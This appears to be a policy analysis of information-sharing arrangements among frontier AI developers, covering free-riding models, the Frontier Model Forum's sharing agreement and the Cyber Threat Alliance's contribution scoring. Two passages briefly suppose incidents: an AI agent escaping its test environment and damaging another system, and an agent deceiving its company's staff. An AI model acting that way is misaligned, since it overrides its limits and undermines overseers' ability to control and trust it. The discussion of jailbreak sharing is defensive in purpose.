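# Why information-sharing arrangements among competing AI developers hold together or break down

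## What competing developers share and why they might stop

An information-sharing club is a group of firms that exchange confidential information under agreed rules and can exclude outsiders. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have run such clubs for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more recently begun to tell each other in confidence about attacks on their models, flaws they have found, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

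AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, but they have some reasons to share information. They face the same attackers, and a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards will often get past another's. They also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance as a way to regulate frontier AI, warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and concludes that the firms need some way to police each other or share what they know.

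The problem is free-riding, in which members receive what others share while contributing little or nothing. Cybersecurity firms have faced it for longer than AI developers have. Daniel (2025) heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security companies exchange data. He writes in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that the industry has talked about sharing for decades and still struggles to sustain high-quality sharing under competitive pressure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still describes an information-sharing gap in frontier AI.

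### What the firms share, and with whom

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of six large companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sorts the information developers share into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should block, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from. Threat information covers who is attacking and how. It often consists of threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack such as a file fingerprint, a network address or a pattern of account behaviour. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause mass harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems.

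Developers learn much of this from incidents, events in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or broke a safety or security boundary. They probably learn more from near misses, which could have become incidents but did no serious harm.

These kinds of information differ a good deal in how much they reveal to rivals about the sender. A suspicious network address reveals almost nothing about the sender's products, but a report that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software reveals that the sender has such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws and began helping defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, a competitor could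 read the warning as news about Anthropic's progress.

Sharing among firms also differs from reporting to a government. Firms share information continuously and usually voluntarily, in several directions, to prevent the next attack. A company reports an incident when an event meets set criteria, typically because a law or order requires it, and the information goes one way, from the company to an authority that oversees it. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Frontier Model Forum says it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

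Most near misses fall below any sensible threshold for compulsory reporting, and the Forum argues in its brief that voluntary channels suit them better. It also warns that companies will tell their rivals less about near misses if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report them. The Forum's members would carry that duty, so they have an interest in narrow thresholds. But the Congressional Research Service has no such stake, and its *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* also lists perceived legal risk among the reasons firms withhold information, along with fears of helping competitors and of a fall in sales or the share price.

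### A good that members can fence off

A government can fine a company that fails to report. A club of companies usually has fewer sanctions, and its main one is to cut a member off from what the others share. Economists call something a club good when many people can use it at once without using it up and its holders can keep others out. A description of a new jailbreak is a club good because five companies can all use it to patch their models equally well, while a company outside the club has to find the jailbreak itself. Elinor Ostrom's studies of irrigation deal with a good that is harder to share, since water that one farmer takes is no longer available to others.

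Members can shut a firm out, so they can require it to share information in order to receive any. They could not enforce this requirement with a public good, such as a warning posted on an open website, because a firm that shared nothing could still read it.

Exclusion is imperfect, though, because an expelled firm loses access only to future reports and keeps the ones it has already received. Additional readers don't use up information, but they do make a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 39% with 49. This risk is one reason for a club to stay small even when more members would mean more reports.

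### Four ways a club fails

Defection means breaking the club's rules by withholding information, leaking what members share, or using it for commercial gain. A club can also fail if members leave, even if no one breaks a rule.

Withholding is the hardest of these to catch, because a company that reports nothing looks the same as one with nothing to report. The others may find out later, when a journalist or a court case reveals an old incident, or when several members trace the same attack and realize that one of them must have seen it first. Counting reports helps less than it seems to, because a firm can send a steady stream of trivial indicators while withholding the one finding that matters or sending it three weeks late.

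When shared information leaks, members often cannot tell who leaked it, because they all had the same document. The leak may also come from the organisation coordinating the exchange rather than from a member, and a single leak can lead a participant to leave. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes how Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security flaws, of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties that included potential competitors. The company cut its ties with CERT in January 2003. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

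Exploiting what one receives is nearly as hard to prove as withholding. A member might redirect its own research after reading about a rival's dangerous capability, or its sales staff might mention the rival's recent trouble to a customer. A use restriction, which limits the purposes for which a member may use what it receives, formally forbids this. But the use happens inside the receiving company, which can nearly always say it already had the same idea. Ding notes that a real test would require comparing the dates of the recipient's actions with its earlier computing and release schedules, and separating efforts to advance capabilities from purely defensive steps. Competitors do not normally show each other such schedules.

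When a company resigns from an information-sharing arrangement, its departure is obvious. But a company can also leave in practice by keeping its seat, sending a junior employee to the calls and contributing nothing, which looks the same from the outside as withholding information.

### Sharing as a repeated game

A small model can show roughly how much poor detection matters. Suppose each of n firms can share one report per period. Sharing costs the sharer c and gives every other member a gain of b. The cost covers staff time, legal review, and whatever the sharer loses because its rivals have gained. If everyone shares, each firm receives B = (n − 1)b and incurs c.

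A firm that withholds information still receives B and saves c, so if the firms interacted only once, none would share, however large B was. Repeated interaction can change that if withholding is punished. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a firm puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Let p be the chance per period that the others detect a firm's withholding and expel it for good. An expelled firm gets nothing from then on.

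For a firm that always shares, membership is worth B − c now, d times that next period, d² times that in the period after, and so on, which adds up to

V = (B − c) / (1 − d).

Withholding once saves c today. With probability p it also costs the firm its membership from the next period on, an expected loss of dpV. Sharing is stable when the saving is no bigger than the loss, so c ≤ dpV. Putting in V and multiplying by 1 − d gives c(1 − d) ≤ dp(B − c), and collecting the terms in c gives

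c/B ≤ dp / (1 − d + dp).

A firm that plans to withhold in every period, and not just once, faces the same condition.

With six firms and b = 1, B = 5. The table shows the highest cost per report at which sharing continues, for patient firms (d = 0.9) and impatient ones (d = 0.5).

| Chance of detection per period (p) | Highest c, d = 0.9 | Highest c, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
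| 0.1 | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 4.09 | 1.67 |

If firms are patient and the chance of detection is 2%, sharing collapses once a report costs more than about 15% of what a member receives. Raising detection to 10% triples the tolerable cost, but going from 50% to certainty only raises it from 4.09 to 4.5, so a club gains most from its first, crude monitoring. The right-hand column is the worrying one for AI, because a company that expects the race to be decided within a year or two has reason to discount later periods heavily, and then even good detection supports only low-cost reports.

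Part of c is the effort of preparing a report, e, and the rest is the loss from rivalry, kB, where k is what the sharer loses for each unit its rivals gain. So c/B = e/B + k. A larger club increases B, which shrinks e/B but leaves k unchanged. At 2% detection and d = 0.9, a firm that loses more than about 15 cents for every dollar its rivals gain will not share, even if the report takes no effort to write.

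The model leaves out several practical factors, including inequality among AI developers. If a leading company learns only half as much from the others as they learn from each other, its ceiling at 10% detection falls from 2.37 to 1.18. The others probably want that company's reports most.

The model also assumes no false accusations. If an honest member has a chance q of being wrongly expelled each period, and a new firm fills the empty seat, the condition becomes c/B ≤ d(p − q) / (1 − d + dp). With 10% detection and a 2% error rate, the ceiling drops to about 1.9. If honest firms are as likely to lose their seats as cheats are, the condition fails for any positive cost.

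Expelling a firm also hurts the remaining members. When six firms become five, each remaining member receives 4 per period instead of 5. The expelled firm no longer hears about new attacks, which matters to the others because one company's accident could damage them all. Members who foresee this may prefer to forgive, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Permanent expulsion for a first offence is therefore a less credible threat than it is in the model.

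*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to security and found that they mostly fail to handle uncertainty, because their solutions need numbers that practitioners do not have. Practitioners also lack values for b, c and p, so the condition shows the direction of each one's effect, and the figures are only illustrations.

### Two founding models, two answers

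Economists began studying why competing firms share information or stop sharing it in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging each industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) through which its firms could exchange security information. Most of the later work builds on two papers from that period, which reach different conclusions.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms, each trying to protect one set of data. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and a fraction of what it learns passes to the other. A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more or receives more information, but each increase helps less than the last. Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave out rivalry by assuming that a breach costs a firm a fixed amount, whether or not its partner suffers one too.

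If an authority sets and enforces the fraction of information each firm shares, each firm spends no more on security than before, and its total expected cost, spending plus expected losses, falls. Security can improve or worsen. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than its expected losses rise. Both firms also spend less on security than would be best for society, because neither counts the protection its spending gives the other.

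Things go wrong once the firms choose for themselves how much to share. The simplest version of the model, in which a dollar's worth of received knowledge replaces a dollar of one's own spending, shows why. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own, and can share either half of what it learns or nothing. Their formula then gives these spending levels, with the same protection for both firms in every cell:

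| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | 6.67 and 6.67 | 10 and 5 |
| Firm 1 shares nothing | 5 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

If both share, firm 1 spends 6.67. If it stops sharing while firm 2 carries on, firm 2 has to do all its own work and spends 10, half of which flows to firm 1, which now gets by on 5. So sharing hurts the sharer even though sending a report is free in this model: a well-informed partner does less research of its own and has less to pass back. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives the firms end up sharing nothing. (A firm whose partner already shares nothing is merely indifferent, as the right-hand column shows. The pull is on pairs in which both share.)

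Gordon and colleagues propose that the club charge each member for the losses its partners suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those partners would expect if everybody behaved well. A member would then bear the full effect of withholding information, and in equilibrium the payments would cancel out. But the club would have to know every member's potential losses and how its spending affects its risk, which is much of what members are reluctant to reveal. As evidence that existing incentives were too weak, Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

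Gal-Or and Ghose add market competition back into the analysis by modeling two firms that sell competing products. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing is risky because a leak about a firm's breaches drives customers away. But it also has a benefit that Gordon and colleagues do not consider. Customers who know that the firms cooperate on security trust both of them more and buy more.

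In this setting sharing and investment reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. Firms also share more when their products are closer substitutes, because sharing eases price competition. When firm 1 shares a report, customers want firm 2's product more, so firm 2 can charge more and firm 1 is under less pressure to cut its own price. This helps firm 1 most when price competition is fiercest, as it is between close substitutes. Larger firms also gain more from sharing. The firms still share less than would maximise their joint profit, and the socially best level is higher still.

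The two models differ on how a rival's report affects the firm that receives it. Gordon and colleagues treat the report as a substitute for the firm's own work, so the recipient does less, whereas Gal-Or and Ghose assume it raises demand, which gives the recipient more reason to invest. Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge that their result depends heavily on this assumption. If sharing lowers a rival's demand, the only symmetric outcome in their model is that nobody shares. If sharing lowers the rival's cost on every unit sold, the rival prices more aggressively, the incentive to share weakens, and behaviour moves back towards the free-riding in Gordon and colleagues' model.

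Whether AI developers share a report with competitors probably depends on what it contains. News of a jailbreak mostly helps the recipient reassure its customers, which favours sharing. A detailed account of a dangerous capability may help the recipient build a better product, and neither model gives much reason to expect firms to volunteer that.

### Later tests and extensions

More recent theory is less optimistic about competition than Gal-Or and Ghose were. *Cyberattacks, Operational Disruption, and Investment in Resilience Measures* (August, Noh and colleagues, 2025) finds that firms share threat information voluntarily only when their market is less competitive and an attack would be highly disruptive. The paper also examines a rule under which only firms that share information can receive it. This rule brings about sharing under some market conditions but fails when competition is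 intense, because sharing then lowers the whole industry's profits. The threat of losing access does not deter firms that would be better off without the exchange. Forced disclosure can help when protective investment is expensive, but it sharply reduces welfare when that investment is inexpensive.

Evidence from actual members of sharing arrangements is scarce. In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) studied 262 ISAC members who exchanged security information through the organization. They asked whether sharing was associated with people's attitudes to it, the effort it took, and whether they expected something in return, hoped to improve their reputation, or trusted that others' information would be useful. They found significant associations between such behavioural factors and how people shared. The study shows only correlation, and only within one kind of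 organization, but it is a useful reminder that the decision to share often falls to a busy employee whose reasons may differ from the company's.

In Ding's model, the only one built for AI, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves. A rival reads it as a sign that the laboratory may be ahead, and decides whether to speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most when the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, with invented values, these laboratories publish 18% of their hazardous findings, other laboratories publish 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Paying laboratories to warn leads to more warnings but also more racing, and if the payment is large enough, the harm from the added racing outweighs the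 benefit of the added protection.

When advanced laboratories can also report to defenders through a confidential channel, they report 31% of their findings, either publicly or confidentially. The rival then accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

Ding's confidential channel works because the rival cannot see it, so the result does not carry over directly to a club of competitors, where the rivals are the recipients. A capability report sent directly to other members is visible to rivals, like Ding's public warning, but reaches fewer defenders. A trusted, neutral third party that received members' information, removed identifying details and passed on the lessons would come closer to the confidential channel in Ding's model. With only six members, though, removing the developer's name from a report may not hide much, since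 the others can often guess which of them has a model that capable.

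## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety and security information with the others in confidence. The Forum has not published the text, but it has described which information the agreement covers, how recipients may use it, and some of what members have exchanged. It has said very little about what happens to a member that doesn't cooperate.

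### Twenty months from mandate to agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. The news site Futurism called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could back its rules with fines or prosecutions. Futurism also noted that Meta and Elon Musk's new AI company were not members. The Forum admitted Meta and Amazon in May 2024.

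The members then spent about a year with their lawyers and technical experts working out what they could share and under what legal protection, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). Meanwhile, they tried the easier step of sharing material they had already published. The Forum made sure that the right researchers at the other companies heard about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's published reports on people misusing its models. These briefings probably built some useful contacts, but they didn't test whether rivals would trust each other with secrets.

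The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the exchange, is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025, which is about $500,000 a member if all of it came from fees. Each company has one seat on the board, and most of the directors work in policy or public affairs. So if the Forum had to discipline a member, the decision would presumably fall to a board on which that member sits.

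### What the agreement covers and allows

The agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern that are unique to frontier AI. An ordinary phishing email to a company's staff, for example, would belong in the older cybersecurity channels. The Forum focuses on dangers to public safety and national security, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

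The Forum's description has no separate category for accidents or near misses. Suppose a company's AI agent gets out of its test environment and damages someone else's system. The company could report the flaw that allowed this, or the agent's autonomy as a capability of concern, but the description doesn't include accounts of the event itself. This gap is surprising because the Forum argues elsewhere that voluntary channels are the best place for reports of near misses.

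In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the nine purposes for which members may use what they receive.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for example with synthetic data that closes a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures for safety and security incidents |
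| Model evaluations | Design tests and staged attacks that look for safety risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

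Nearly every entry is explicitly limited to safety or security. A member therefore may not quote a rival's report in a sales pitch or use it to plan a product, and doing so would at least be recognisable as a breach.

The use restriction is harder to apply to evaluations. Suppose one company reports that its unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and describes the test it used. The use restriction allows a second company to run the same test on its own model to check for a security risk. The second company's researchers then know how far behind they are, which can influence what the company trains next. The first company has therefore lost some of its competitive advantage by reporting, even though no one has broken the restriction.

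The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep the exchange secure, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not said who inside a member company may read a report, whether reports carry the sender's name, or what a company must do with old reports when it leaves.

The members also accept that some findings should not be shared at all. In March 2025, ten days before it announced the agreement, the Forum published a three-tier scheme for the results of biological safety tests. Some results would go to the public, some only to trusted experts, and the rest would stay private. The scheme makes sense for a result that could help someone build a weapon, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to keep back the kind of finding its rivals would most like to see. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that withholds a finding is being cautious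 or free-riding.

### Who belongs and who is outside

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* (2024) lists three conditions a company must meet to join, none of which obliges it to share any reports. The company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging the risks, publishing guidelines for dealing with them, supporting outside research, and having a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in workshops and activities and pay towards the Forum's work for at least three years.

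The Frontier Model Forum's capability condition for membership is fairly loose. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leaders by most of a year and still qualify. The founders' 2023 definition was much stricter and covered only models that surpassed the most advanced ones then in existence. The safety condition has some substance. By February 2026, every member had published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks set the capability level at which a model needs extra testing or protection.

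Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He said all six are party to the sharing agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

Two months later the home page of the Frontier Model Forum showed only the four founders, but this is weak evidence that anyone had left. The page also promoted a report from April 2025, when Amazon and Meta had already been members for eleven months, so its list of names was incomplete even when that report was new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its announcements whose latest entry is from 31 July 2026, records no departure. In November an Amazon executive publicly endorsed a new Forum project and said the company had contributed to it. Meta made no statement then, and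 the last explicit confirmation of its membership came from Meserole in June. The Forum most likely still has six members, though Meta's membership is slightly less certain than the others'.

xAI, Musk's company, is the most obvious American company missing from the Forum. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that it was one of six firms that signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia, which isn't a Forum member either, also signed. Every Chinese developer is outside the Forum too, since all six Forum members are American.

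In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it said it was working on this and exploring exchanges with governments. It has not named a company or a date, or said whether non-members would have to pay fees or meet the safety condition. If they don't, existing members might wonder what they get for their own fees. Each new recipient also makes a leak more likely. But if xAI is left out, a jailbreak that all the members have fixed may still work on its models.

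AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that independent researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models can contact each company separately, or tell one and hope it tells the others. The agreement makes it easier for a member to share the jailbreak, but a member seems free to fix its own model and keep quiet.

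### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Their work under the agreement has also produced test datasets for dual-use prompts and guidance on how models should respond to them. These prompts could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how to exploit a software flaw. In May the Forum added that the first year of sharing had led to definite safety and security improvements at member companies.

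These results are plausible, and a shared collection of jailbreaks is worth having. But the Forum has published no counts, and nobody outside knows how many reports members sent, whether all six sent any, how quickly they sent them, or which defences changed as a result. Only the Forum, which its members fund and govern, has reported the improvements. Some secrecy is necessary because attackers could use a list of unfixed flaws. The Forum could still publish a few figures without harm, such as how many members sent at least one report in each category during the year and how long the others typically took to act on a serious one.

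The Forum says that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but its examples are vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and protocols. It gives no example of one company telling another about a dangerous capability. That fits the earlier argument that senders lose the most by sharing capability reports, but it doesn't prove that members are withholding them, because the Forum would also have the best reasons not to describe such reports.

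A recent framework for rating jailbreaks might eventually make contributions easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* combines four scores for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities: how much capability the jailbreak provides, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework that it worked on with the partners in its programme for cyber defenders.

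The Forum presents its framework as a way to decide which problems to fix first. It could also show whether a member is contributing anything useful, because a member that shared forty trivial jailbreaks would no longer appear to contribute more than one that shared a single serious jailbreak. The Forum has not proposed using it that way, and it may be too early to try, because the framework covers only cyber jailbreaks and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

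### Sharing evidence of copying

The best-known use of the agreement concerns distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, an outsider does it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a "student" model on the answers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats such copying as a safety risk because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told the House subcommittee that hackers linked to foreign states could use such copies against the United States, and that anyone can misuse a copy if a developer releases it openly. Both points are reasonable, but copying also threatens the companies' sales, so they would want to stop it even if every copy were safe.

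The companies raised the issue publicly within two weeks. On 12 February 2026, Google published a report on the threat and OpenAI wrote to a House committee. On 23 February, Anthropic published an account of how it detects and prevents distillation attacks, and the Forum published its brief the same day. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models.

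Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the companies had announced it. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) claims that Chinese copying "has begun to turn foes into friends".

The agreement might hold because its members can have a competitor in common. If OpenAI closes the accounts of a developer that is copying its models, that developer can open new ones with Anthropic, and it will end up competing with both companies. Warning Anthropic helps a rival but also weakens the competitor they share, so OpenAI gives up less by sharing the information than it otherwise would.

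Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report is worth a total of $5 to the other five members. Sending it takes 25 cents of effort, and the sender loses 20 cents for each dollar its rivals gain, so the total cost is $1.25. In the earlier model, patient firms with a 2% chance of detection stop sharing once a report costs more than about 76 cents, so nobody sends this one. If the sender also recovers 15 cents for each dollar its rivals gain, because the copier is worse off, the cost falls to 50 cents and firms keep sharing. If it recovers more than 25 cents per dollar, it gains from sending the report even if nobody checks and the others send nothing in return.

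A company might instead tell other members about its own failure, for example that one of its agents deceived its staff or that thieves got into the servers holding its model. The others may learn something valuable, but the disclosure doesn't hurt a common outside rival. It also shows competitors where the company is weak, and the company risks lawsuits and lost customers if the story gets out. A common outside rival therefore probably makes sharing easier, so the April episode is poor evidence that members would be equally open about their own mistakes.

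The episode is limited evidence even about outside rivals. Bloomberg named three of the six members, and nobody has said how much information they exchanged or whether sharing it stopped any copying. The companies may also have cooperated mainly because the stakes were high, in which case they might cooperate over an internal failure that threatened all of them.

The more the Forum's members define themselves against Chinese developers, the harder it becomes to warn those developers about a dangerous flaw, even when everyone would benefit. Firms also detect copying from patterns in customer behaviour, so a mistaken report could lead several competitors to cut off the same innocent customer. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows firms to share, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

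### How the design handles the four kinds of failure

The agreement is weakest at preventing withholding. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that sends nothing does not seem to break any rule. The Forum has announced no minimum contribution, no audit of what members know and no penalty for withholding. Such terms might exist in the unpublished text, but the Forum doesn't mention them in its descriptions of the agreement, even though it describes permitted uses in some detail. If withholding is allowed, members don't face the threat of expulsion that sustains sharing in the earlier model, and better detection of withholding does little by itself.

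Members can still respond informally. With only six companies, they will soon notice who never sends a report, and they can send less themselves. How well this works depends on whether a sender can choose who receives a report, which the Forum hasn't disclosed. If it can, members can exclude a free-rider and keep sharing with everyone else. If every report goes to all six, members can punish one company only by withholding reports from the other four as well, and the exchange could gradually stop.

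Leaks are less of a concern while the Forum has so few members. Bloomberg's sources revealed that three members were exchanging evidence about copying, and perhaps one of the companies wanted this known. Telling a reporter that an exchange exists does much less damage than passing on its contents. The Forum has not said whether it marks copies of shared material or logs who opens them, which would help it trace a leak.

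Members can cite the nine permitted uses when someone exploits a report for commercial gain, but the Forum has published nothing about how it would investigate a complaint. The Forum says the agreement's narrow scope lets it bring together the teams that work directly on each risk, which should help prevent such misuse if reports stay with those teams. But in an AI company, the people who make a model safe often work closely with the people who make it more capable, so the separation may be weak in practice.

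The three-year funding commitment only mildly discourages companies from leaving the Forum, because the sums are tiny for companies of this size. If it runs from the date a company joined, the founders' commitments ended in July 2026, and Amazon's and Meta's will end in May 2027. The commitment also ties companies to the Forum rather than to the information exchange. Meserole calls the exchange a "side agreement", which suggests that a company could leave it and remain a member of the Forum.

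Members seem more likely to shift their sharing elsewhere than to leave the Forum formally. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). The same three companies plan a new standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). If they come to share their most important information mainly among themselves, the Forum would keep its six members but lose much of its best information. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell without published counts of what members share through the Forum.

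### Narrow and voluntary

The Forum defends both its narrow scope and its reliance on voluntary participation. It argues that a vague mandate produces a flood of unusable reports and leaves gaps because no one knows who should receive what. A short list of well-defined risks, it says, lets the right specialists talk to each other, and they keep participating because they learn something. The Forum argues that participation should be voluntary because sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear that a report will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage.

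The argument for a narrow scope is fairly convincing, because six busy security teams will get more from a few serious jailbreaks than from many miscellaneous complaints about AI. However, the scope should also have a category for accidents and near misses.

A private group can bind its members by contract and exclude those who break the terms, so Futurism's objection that governments could not enforce the Forum's rules is only partly relevant. The more serious doubt is whether the Forum does this. A company considering joining can presumably read the agreement before it signs, but regulators and the public have to rely on the Forum's assurance that the exchange works.

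The case for voluntary sharing also doesn't separate the freedom to stay out from the freedom to withhold information after joining. A company that can decide whether to join is more likely to trust the others, and forcing it to join might produce only empty reports. But neither point justifies letting a member receive everything and send nothing. Membership of the Forum is voluntary too, and members still have to pay for three years.

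## The Cyber Threat Alliance and its minimum contribution

The Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for rival security companies, requires each member to earn a minimum number of points for what it contributes, so no member can receive data without sharing any. The rule has changed a good deal since 2014, mainly because members could satisfy the first version too easily with data of little value.

### From a handshake to a non-profit

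Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks formed the Alliance in May 2014, and McAfee and Symantec joined that September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cyber Threat Alliance Names Former White House Cybersecurity Head As President*. At first its members had only a handshake agreement and a nondisclosure agreement, and staff worked on it in the evenings and at weekends. Rick Howard, then chief security officer of Palo Alto Networks, explains in SearchSecurity's *Q&A* that security companies had not shared intelligence before because they wanted to sell it. The four chief executives decided this was a mistake. Howard says their companies mostly had the same intelligence anyway, so they could pool it and compete on their products.

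Four more companies had joined by 2015, and the founders then stopped admitting members because each new one meant more work. That summer the chief executives asked for proof that the exchange was worth the effort. Analysts from the four founders spent 90 days studying one criminal campaign, which used the CryptoWall 3 ransomware to encrypt victims' files and demand payment. Palo Alto Networks' *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing* reports that each founder knew something about the campaign that the others did not.

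The founders then paid to set up a non-profit, which they announced in February 2017. Cisco and Check Point joined them on its board, and Michael Daniel, formerly Barack Obama's cybersecurity adviser, became its president. Governments cannot be members. The Alliance had 12 members later that year and, according to Biometric Update's *NEC joins Cyber Threat Alliance*, 20 by October 2018. CyberCX (2023), an Australian company that had just joined, reported 36 by June 2023. New members in 2026 include Motorola Solutions, the blockchain investigator Uppsala Security (2026) and the technology company Ikusi (2026), which brings data from Latin America. The Alliance doesn't seem to publish figures on departures, so some members may have left even as the total rose.

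### From counting samples to scoring them

The founders had noticed that a few large members of the banks' information-sharing centre did most of the sharing, while hundreds of small ones only read the results. So they required every member to share 1,000 unique malware samples a day. Howard received a daily report showing whether any company, including his own, had missed the target. "Phone calls are made, we yell at each other because we're competitors," he told SearchSecurity, and the company fixed the problem for the next day.

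The target was easy to check but far too low. Palo Alto Networks alone collected 20 million samples a week, so it could comply by sharing 0.035% of them, and it didn't have to choose useful ones. The CryptoWall project also showed that a higher count would not have solved the problem. Palo Alto Networks found that one partner might send 100 indicators too common for analysts to tie to any particular campaign, while another might send a single indicator that identified the whole campaign.

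By late 2017 the Alliance had replaced the count with a score. A submission now consisted of an "observable", such as a malicious file or a network address, and any context the member could add, such as which group probably used it or which industry it targeted. Daniel explained in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* that an observable new to the Alliance earned 5 points, each piece of context earned 10, and a member needed at least 10,000 points a day.

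Here is how a member that sent 500 observables in one day might have scored:

| What the member sends | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New observables, each with two pieces of context | 250 | 25 | 6,250 |
| New observables without context | 150 | 5 | 750 |
| Observables the Alliance already has, without context | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Day's score | 500 | | 7,000 |

This member is 3,000 points short. It could find another 600 new observables or add two pieces of context to each of the 150 that have none. The formula makes the second option attractive, and that option is probably also more useful, because context helps the other companies judge whether a threat matters to their customers.

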